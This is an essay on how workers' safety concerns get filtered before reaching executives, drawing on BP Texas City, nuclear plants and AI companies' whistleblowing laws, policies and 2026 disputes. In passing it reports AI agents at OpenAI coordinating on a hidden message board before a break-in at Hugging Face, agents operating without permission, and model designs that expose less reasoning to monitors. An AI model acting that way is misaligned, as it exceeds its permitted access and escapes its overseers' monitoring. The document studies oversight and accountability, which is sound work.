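A finding can also change when managers turn it into an action plan. At BP, criticism of how managers handled major hazards twice led to more attention to workers' behaviour. In 2003, BP auditors told Texas City's managers to stop tolerating overdue maintenance and unaddressed major risks. They responded with a programme largely about whether workers followed the rules. In 2004, auditors in London found a lack of understanding of major hazards at many BP sites, and the head of refining ordered reviews of routine work and vehicle safety.

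An assessor can look for this by tracing an old finding as they would a worker's concern, comparing the original wording with the summary, the board paper and the action plan, and then checking whether anything changed in the plant. Repeated findings are an especially easy indicator to check. The head of Texas City was disappointed by the 2003 audit because "many things have shown up before", and studies in 2002, 2003 and 2004 identified many of the same maintenance problems.

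Records of unfinished work also help to detect whether safety concerns are being filtered. By the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33 per cent of the actions recommended by its investigations of process safety incidents. Its overall completion rate for process safety actions had fallen from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible pointed out that BP had removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003.

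Secrecy makes such checks harder for outsiders. BP withheld the Telos report as confidential until November 2005, according to *Two Internal BP Report Highly Critical of Company's Safety Practices* (2005). Boeing's expert panel had to sign non-disclosure agreements that kept proprietary information out of its report. Some interviewees told the panel that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not report what the lawyers said, but such a briefing may make an interviewee more guarded.

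### The sites where nothing happened

These cases are famous because disasters followed, but many workplaces with equally bad survey results have had no disaster, and few journalists ask for their surveys. Lloyd's Register also found that fear of reprisals was common on the three other rigs it visited, and none of them exploded that spring. After Texas City, the United Steelworkers' *Beyond Texas City* (2007) reported on a survey of union leaders at US refineries. HR Specialist's *Survey says half of refineries as dangerous as BP Texas City* gives the number of refineries as 51 and describes similar conditions as pervasive. The union had an interest in that conclusion, but if it is even roughly right, Texas City's results would not have distinguished it from many other refineries.

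A good assessment would produce many such cases. Suppose that 25 refineries have a poor safety culture and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year, while 25 others have a good one and a 0.25 per cent chance. An assessor sorts all 50 correctly. The chance that a given poor refinery gets through the next ten years without a disaster is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An executive who ignored a bad result would therefore seem to be right nine times out of ten, even though the risk was four times as high as at a good refinery. Over the decade, we would expect two or three disasters at the poor refineries and perhaps one at the good ones, which is too few to show that the assessor's method works.

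The hindsight objection is therefore a good reason not to treat bad survey results as a forecast of disaster, but it hardly justifies ignoring them. Workers at Texas City said that equipment was in poor condition and that budget cuts were making it worse. BP could have checked both claims without estimating the chance of an explosion.

### Whether survey scores predict performance

Because disasters are rare, researchers usually compare survey scores with more common events. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared site performance with survey scores from 2,876 workers at 63 U.S. nuclear sites, nearly all the sites in the country. Sites with better scores tended to do better on several measures of performance in the same period. The evidence on later performance was weaker, and the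 researchers concluded only that the scores may be related to it.

With 63 sites, a correlation must be about 0.25 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones. Even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9 per cent of the variation between sites. A correlation of that size might help a regulator decide where to inspect first, but it could not show that a particular plant was safe. Davis-Besse's scores, for example, were high just before workers found the hole in its reactor head.

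*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), which pooled the results of many studies, mainly of accidents and injuries at work, found that groups with a better shared safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries (a correlation of about −0.39). The correlation was weaker for individuals' own perceptions of the climate, at about −0.14. This supports comparing units as well as individuals, although a group score can hide the one person who knows about a hazard.

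Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, but injuries predicted later climate slightly better, at about −0.29. Safety climate surveys may therefore partly measure how staff react to accidents that have already happened.

Injuries are also a doubtful stand-in for disasters. BP's executives took comfort from falling injury rates at Texas City, and a Transocean spokesman said the Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time incident, according to Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*. Injury figures can improve because people are afraid to report injuries. Texas City's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". A survey that correctly detected that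 fear could look inaccurate if a researcher compared it with the injury log.

None of these studies measured filtering itself. To do that, researchers would have to trace a sample of concerns at many sites and test whether more of them reached senior management at the sites with better survey scores. They could do this without waiting for an explosion, but companies would have to let them read the records.

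## What AI companies must do, and say they do, to hear concerns

A European code of practice and a Californian law both cover how AI companies hear their staff's safety concerns. Only the Californian law requires a company to report any of those concerns to its executives and directors. Companies otherwise mostly set their own rules for handling concerns, and few have published them.

### The EU's code of practice

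The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose what it calls systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show they meet them. In a statement printed with the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool. They assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

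Measure 8.3 commits companies that sign the code to "promote a healthy risk culture". It then gives seven examples of indicators, of which these are the most relevant to filtering:

- The company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and lets people challenge them.
- "Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework.
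- "Internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately."

A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's duties, but can do so in another way. Even a company that has signed doesn't have to run a survey, because the indicators are only examples and the list joins them with "and/or".

The survey example would also be a weak test for filtering. It is about willingness to raise concerns, so Mara's company would pass with its 92 per cent. Because it describes a favourable result, a company that asks searching questions and finds widespread fear would do worse than one that asks easy questions. The example about reporting channels is better because it concerns what people do, although the code doesn't explain who judges whether the company's response was appropriate.

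Measure 8.1 could do more to prevent filtering, although it doesn't mention staff concerns. The code presumes that a large company has met this measure if, among other things, a board committee oversees the management of systemic risks and an executive who does not run research or product development monitors it. Such an executive has less reason than a head of product to soften a concern that would delay a launch. Signatories must also keep records of their key decisions about systemic risks and show these to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could use the records to trace a concern if someone told it which concern to look for.

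### California's anonymous channel

The California Legislature went further in SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The relevant part applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must provide an anonymous internal channel that works as follows:

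1. A "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, reports a danger. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.
2. The company updates that person every month on its investigation and on anything it has done in response.
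3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It leaves out any officer or director whom the disclosure accuses of wrongdoing.

The third duty directly addresses filtering. A concern that enters this channel is supposed to reach senior management regardless of what the managers in between think of it, which is more than the NRC asks of nuclear companies. The monthly updates help with the last step of the path, which is answering the person who raised the concern.

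However, few concerns will qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that the harm from a new kind of risk is very hard to estimate, and warns that the threshold could discourage people from reporting. Someone with evidence equivalent to 3 late openings in 40 tests may well decide it doesn't meet the standard.

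The law also leaves unclear who may use the channel. As LawAI reads it, "covered employee" could mean a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and the term excludes contractors, who often do safety testing. If only a few people are eligible, the company can more easily guess who made a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. The channel has to be "reasonable", but the law doesn't define the word, so a company's own lawyers could perhaps run the channel.

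SB 53 protects fewer employees from retaliation than it allows to report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and have no claim under this law. If an employee does qualify and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of this size, though a lawsuit could cost it much more.

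LawAI expects the quarterly rule to give boards an accurate overview of employees' concerns, but the law doesn't specify whether directors must see the original words, and a company might argue that a summary is enough. Directors would learn as little from "one concern about testing, reviewed and closed" as Mara's chief executive learned from "relief valves tested".

Three months can also be too long. At OpenAI, about 46 days passed between the first known sighting of the agents' message board and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. If somebody had reported the board through this channel on the first day, and the next quarterly report had been equally likely to fall on any day of the following 91, the chance of its reaching the directors before the break-in would have been

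46 / 91 ≈ 0.51.

In practice, the message board might not have struck anyone as a catastrophic risk at first.

### New York and Congress

New York's frontier AI law, as the governor signed it in December 2025, forbade retaliation against employees and contractors who reported safety concerns to the company or the state's attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 removed that section and the yearly independent audit requirement. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no equivalent of California's internal channel.

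This matters less for retaliation than it might seem because, as LawAI notes, New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and people who report a danger to public health, even a danger to one person. But that law doesn't ensure that concerns reach the board.

No federal law protects AI staff specifically. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That June, Grassley and a Democratic senator had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, he had tried to get the Act through the Senate by unanimous consent.

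The federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this suits AI better than California's threshold, because many of the most serious risks are uncertain and not yet illegal. The bill would mainly make people less likely to stay silent, and would do little to prevent concerns from being softened or blocked before they reach senior management.

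### What OpenAI's policy promises

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, was the most comprehensive any leading AI company had published at the time, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies and campaigns for those companies to publish their policies.

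The policy encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work. They can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use an anonymous line that Compliance manages and can use to ask follow-up questions. Compliance and subject experts then try to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. This is close to the right question, which is whether senior management overruled a concern or never heard it. Compliance may conclude that suitable people are already dealing with the concern, or may escalate it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

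The policy's wording is broader than California's law in some respects and weaker in others:

| | SB 53 requires | OpenAI's policy promises |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report anonymously | Covered employees | All staff, including contractors |
| Who receives the report | Any "reasonable" process | Compliance |
| What the person hears back | An update every month | Word that the review has ended |
| When directors see it | At least every quarter | If Compliance thinks it appropriate |
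| Published numbers and outcomes | No | No |
| Survey of staff | No | No |

OpenAI may well do more than its policy requires, and the law, where it applies, binds the company regardless of the policy. But an employee who reads only the policy would not learn that directors are supposed to see these disclosures. The policy's firmest deadlines, an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, are in the procedure for misconduct, while the separate procedure for safety concerns has no deadlines.

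Staff can use these channels to bypass all their managers, but it is less clear whether they can bypass the company's lawyers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in a dispute. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance but could not tell how independent Compliance is of lawyers and executives.

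The policy also offers no appeal and no direct route to the board committee. Suppose a researcher thinks a test for dangerous abilities is too easy. Compliance might consult the people who designed the test, since they know it best. If the designers are satisfied with it, the concern may go no further, even though the researcher used the correct channel and nobody broke a rule.

The policy prohibits retaliation, but that doesn't show whether retaliation occurred in a particular case. For example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. They say the company punished them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

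### What the other companies have published

Anthropic has published less than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that the company publicly identified three main channels for safety concerns, with protections for confidentiality. Anthropic gave further details in its answers to the institute's questionnaire, including whom its policy covers and how it protects people who report to outsiders. By January 2026 it had also published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. This is narrower than a policy on safety concerns in general, because an employee who thinks that Anthropic is following its scaling policy, but that the scaling policy is too weak, has no breach to report.

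AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Outsiders therefore could not check who receives a report, whether it can bypass managers and lawyers, or whether the board sees it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it applies only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason, since people deciding whether to work there might also want to read it. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs.

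None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives or what became of them, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Companies in other industries have shown that publishing such data is possible. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

### How outsiders grade these arrangements

AIWI grades only how open the companies are. A company reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how well the system works. A company could therefore reach Level 1 with a terrible policy, or Level 2 with figures showing frequent retaliation. AIWI placed OpenAI at Level 1 and the other four at Level 0. Its table still marks Anthropic's policy as not public, although AIWI has reported on the narrower policy that Anthropic released.

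In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute grades both the quality and the openness of companies' whistleblowing policies. For unpublished policies, the institute relies on what companies choose to disclose. The questionnaire printed in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lets a company select "prefer not to answer" and skip all the questions on whistleblowing. This makes refusals visible, but the answers companies do give are still self-reported.

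SaferAI, a research organisation, grades the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each score, so a company can see what it lacks. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

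The criteria for risk culture are part of risk governance, which also covers audit, board oversight and the people whose job is to challenge decisions. The median score for governance was 20 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap with known methods. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be well placed to trace a concern through the company's records.

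### One sentence at two companies

AIWI counted the separate review procedure for safety concerns among the three most important improvements in OpenAI's 2026 policy. Under this procedure, Compliance "may escalate the issue to senior leadership" or to other bodies "as appropriate".

Two companies could adopt this sentence word for word and each receive 40 safety concerns from staff in a year. At the first, Compliance might forward the 12 most serious to the board committee in the employees' own words. At the second, Compliance might close all 40 without forwarding any, because suitable people are already dealing with them. A grader who reads the two policies would have to give both companies the same score.

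A stricter grader might mark both companies down for using the word "may". Stelling and colleagues criticise this kind of language in safety frameworks because outsiders cannot tell what it commits a company to. Changing "may" to "must" would raise both scores, but it might not change what the second company's Compliance team does.

The figures that AIWI wants companies to publish at Level 2 would help more. They include the number of reports, their outcomes, how satisfied the people who made them were, and how many of those people have since left. If the two companies also disclosed how many reports reached the board, readers would see 12 at one and none at the other, but they still wouldn't know about concerns that nobody reported.

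Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. AIWI considers publication necessary, because outsiders cannot assess a system they cannot see, but not sufficient. Staff can also learn from published policies which channels exist. Stelling and colleagues add that comparing documents shows which commitments are feasible, because a company can hardly call a practice unrealistic if a competitor has already adopted it. Regular scoring also makes it harder for companies to weaken a commitment quietly.

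Some written commitments also have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. LawAI adds that the law protects any employee who reasonably believes the company is violating its framework and reports this to the authorities. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is separate from its framework, so a promise to send every serious concern to the board within a week would be easier to enforce if the company put it in the framework.

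## What is known about whether concerns reach the leaders of AI companies

Outsiders rely on staff who talk, surveys, and the few investigators the companies have let in to learn what happens to concerns inside AI companies. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent safety-culture assessment of a leading AI company, although a company may have commissioned one and kept it private. The existing evidence leaves little doubt that general worries about AI reach chief executives, but there is much less evidence about whether specific technical warnings do.

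### The complaints of 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI faced controversy over non-disparagement agreements that made departing employees promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested (already earned) shares. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and that the policy no longer exists. AIWI cites a claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

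The agreements restricted what former staff could say about OpenAI, but did not stop current staff from warning executives. However, former staff are often an assessor's most candid source, and a former researcher who described an ignored warning might have put their shares at risk.

That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for a "right to warn", as *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* recounts. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement clauses, provide a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let staff take concerns to the public, and not retaliate. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Verge, probably because they expected to suffer for signing. However, the letter was about the freedom to raise concerns, so it can't show how often concerns failed to reach executives.

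Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned that spring and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, so the leaders presumably knew his view and overruled it. Filtering is more likely to have occurred in an inquiry into Sam Altman, the chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. If so, anyone who was afraid of Altman had to either give their name or stay silent.

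### General worries get through

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at such companies. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Staff at several companies then directly urged their top executives to pause, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress.

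The concern that AI is advancing too fast has reached senior management, and some executives repeat it in public. Executives can learn from a petition how many people are worried, but they are unlikely to learn from it that a particular test environment has a flaw. An executive who discusses human extinction on stage may not have heard of the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May.

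*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Several employees of leading companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. If executives are out of touch, concerns may be getting weakened before they reach them, whereas executives who understand the danger and choose profit are overruling the people who raised it.

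Interviews like these can't show which is happening, partly because the staff disagree. Some of Mills's sources think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. An executive who agrees with the optimists will look out of touch to everybody else. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

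### Specific warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October 2026. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

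If this account is right, nobody filtered the warning before the executives overruled it. But their reply about deadlines doesn't show that they understood what unmonitored agents might do, so part of the concern may have been lost. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August, so concerns that executives know about can still fail to reach the people trying to oversee them.

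Another concern at OpenAI is easier to trace. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Safety researchers read those steps to catch misbehaviour. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to an outside proposal against such designs in an internal channel. The channel's two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

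This concern reached senior management because Balesni could talk to its members directly. Pachocki also said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor. OpenAI's leaders may have overruled the concern, or they may have shared it but been unwilling to hold back unless their competitors did too.

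Testimony is better at revealing that executives overruled a warning than that managers softened it. An employee can tell a reporter that an executive turned them down, but may never find out that a manager cut their warning to one harmless line. The warnings about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, and became public only because a break-in forced OpenAI to reconstruct what its staff had seen. Press interviews could therefore make executives look as if they hear everything and ignore it, even at a company where most warnings never reach them.

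### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, a news site had reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face incident.

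The two sides disagree about almost everything that matters:

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information | Their outspokenness about safety or their work with outside researchers |
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI had not approved Signal, the app they used, but this was not the only reason | Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and talking to METR was Korbak's job |
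| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI gave it as the reason, although she had opened one email by mistake and reported it |
| Evidence | OpenAI keeps individual employment matters private | OpenAI gave them nothing in writing, and they never shared confidential information |

In a note that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that critical debates about safety happened every day. They also described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but did not explain it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as saying it had found a "pattern of misconduct".

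Outsiders can't determine the motive for the dismissals, because OpenAI has not published the evidence, and messages that might have supported either side may have been deleted automatically. Koch and his co-authors emphasize that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent evaluators. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence of the motive because the leak inquiry had already been running for weeks.

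A better test would be how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. Its account would be much more believable if it had dismissed several employees who used unapproved apps to discuss confidential work but had never criticised its approach to safety. Warnings to others for the same conduct would instead make the researchers' account much more believable. An assessor would need the personnel files, and would also have to count cases in which managers knew of a violation and did nothing.

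### What would show a chilling effect

Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, the dismissals could have had a chilling effect, which under the NRC's definition depends on what people perceive. Other employees could have concluded that talking about safety is dangerous, especially if they don't know what the violations were.

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that before the dismissals staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Financial Express reports that the letter also said employees no longer knew which kinds of work with outside experts were allowed. The three know the people involved, but their account is secondhand and they have a stake in the dispute.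 OpenAI has a stake too, and nervous employees could be staying silent even if confident colleagues hold lively debates.

An assessor could check whether staff raised fewer concerns under their own names after the dismissals. Suppose OpenAI's safety teams raised 24 such concerns in the three months before the dismissals and 12 in the three months after. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop that large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

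However, the three researchers were unusually outspoken, so their departure alone would lower the count. If they had raised 8 of the 24, the fair comparison would be between 16 and 12, and chance would produce a drop of that size more than a quarter of the time. The assessor would also want figures for teams that had no dealings with outside evaluators, because a company-wide rush to finish a model could lower the count in every team. As at Davis-Besse, people may file more reports while growing less confident, so the assessor should also ask staff in private.

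Wang predicted that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, which is easier to check. If evaluators invite 50 people to talk privately and only 4 accept, that is a warning sign, particularly if far more accepted before October. Evaluators could also ask those who come whether they know what they are allowed to discuss, because confusion about the rules can keep people quiet even when they aren't afraid. A page of clear instructions would largely fix that.

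### A survey without published results

AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. Its topics include barriers to speaking up, the channels available and how companies evaluate concerns once someone has raised them. The core part takes five minutes and an extended part another ten, and respondents can also book an interview. The ethics board of Coventry University approved the survey.

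AIWI's anonymous survey is open to people at six companies, so it has to keep out impostors. AIWI recruits through particular routes, which it calls "verified entry points", to get some idea of where respondents came from. It also asks about small details that only insiders should know, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory answers. These checks should catch a casual outsider, but probably not someone who recently left one of the companies or an employee with a grudge who carefully fills in the form twice.

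The checks also seem to conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. It may only mean timings and clicks, which needn't identify anyone. But the people the survey most needs to reach are likely to read the small print, and the inconsistency may deter them from responding.

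Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This probably persuades some nervous people to take part, but it makes the results harder to use. If 300 people answered and 120 left out their employer, the other 180 would average 30 per company. Even if those 30 were a random sample, which they won't be, the margin of error for one company would be about 18 percentage points. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies anyway, so respondents have no reason to make their own employer look good.

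AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. The most useful parts will probably be the accounts of what happened to particular concerns, because the percentages will only describe people who responded to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI has separately collected stories from 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous people in AI and big technology companies. These can show how concerns get lost, but not how often that happens.

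### The 82 per cent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports October 2026 figures from a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was cited by 42 per cent, and fear of losing shares by 40 per cent.

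Readers can't tell whether these figures apply to the leading AI companies without knowing whom the agency asked. "AI workers" could mean researchers at Anthropic, or anyone who has added a chatbot to a shop's website. It also matters how the agency found them. A paid online panel attracts people who will claim to work in AI to earn a few dollars, while a link posted in a discussion of AI safety attracts people who are already worried. Readers also need to know who paid for the survey and whether the sponsor benefits from an alarming result.

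Even with a perfect sample, the question's wording would be a problem. It covers silence about three kinds of concern in one kind of setting, but the result was headlined as silence about safety. The 82 per cent would include an engineer who thought a demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy and kept quiet in front of the sales team. It would also include one who said nothing in a meeting but sent the chief executive a detailed email that afternoon.

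The figure is also less unusual than it looks. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, which was not about AI, the share was 85 per cent. The two questions differ, but the results together suggest that most people in most industries have kept quiet at some point.

### Why AI companies are harder to assess

Mara's company can settle the argument about its relief valve with a few more tests on a hot day, but many of the hazards that worry AI researchers have no such test. Nobody can test now whether next year's model will deceive its monitors, and well-informed people disagree about how likely that is. A manager who writes "some researchers consider this design risky" may therefore be softening a concern or fairly reporting the disagreement.

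The assessor can trace a concern about a model's design without deciding who is right, by checking whether senior management received the researcher's own estimate of the danger, the reasons for it and what evidence would change the researcher's mind. If the original was "I think there is a 10 per cent chance that we lose the ability to monitor this model" and the board read "monitoring remains an area of research", the researcher's estimate was lost, whether or not it was sensible.

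Widespread worry about AI also makes specific concerns harder to find with surveys. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Fortune cites, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. If an assessor asks staff at an AI company whether its technology could cause serious harm, a large share may say yes, and the assessor will not be able to pick out the one person who has found a flaw in next week's test. The assessor has to ask a narrower question, such as "Do you know of a problem in a current model or test that could cause serious harm and that nobody is fixing?"

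The teams most likely to find such problems are small. In 2024, the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI fell from about 30 to about 16, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. If 60 per cent of 16 people answer a survey, the company gets about 10 answers, barely enough for a minimum group size of 10. If the company splits them into two teams of eight, it can't publish either team's result even when everyone replies. Written comments can also reveal who wrote them, since many of these people have published widely and AI models can recognise their writing. In 2026, a comment about models hiding their reasoning would also have pointed to a handful of people at OpenAI, including Balesni and Korbak.

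Employees with unvested shares have more to lose by raising concerns. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and employees normally lose the unvested ones when they leave. A researcher who receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million if dismissed after one year, and more if the share price had risen. Shares also give staff a reason to hope that a model of doubtful safety ships on time, which may affect what they notice as well as what they say. An assessor with personnel data could check whether people raise concerns or resign more often soon after a large block vests.

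AI companies also reorganise quickly. OpenAI shut down Leike's team the week he resigned and moved its work into other groups. A team's scores can't be compared between two years if the team no longer exists, so the assessor would have to follow individuals through a confidential survey. Annual surveys are also slow. Balesni and Korbak had not yet joined OpenAI when they co-led a paper in 2025, and OpenAI had dismissed them by October 2026, so a yearly survey might have reached them only once. Tracing a concern within a few weeks, while the people who handled it still work there and remember it, is likely to be more productive.

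### Outsiders on the company's terms

The NRC ordered the owner of Millstone to accept independent overseers, whereas outside assessors have mostly worked at AI companies by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. Until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could withdraw without any announcement. It could also redact that information. METR acknowledges that this arrangement affected its reporting. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it needs good relationships with the companies to continue its work.

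OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation were narrower. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI's conduct of its own investigation was out of scope. The report therefore describes communication between agents in detail but provides little evidence about how information passed from employees to executives.

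Korbak had complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. Somebody evidently listened to a request for more access, although the public accounts don't show whether it was Korbak's.

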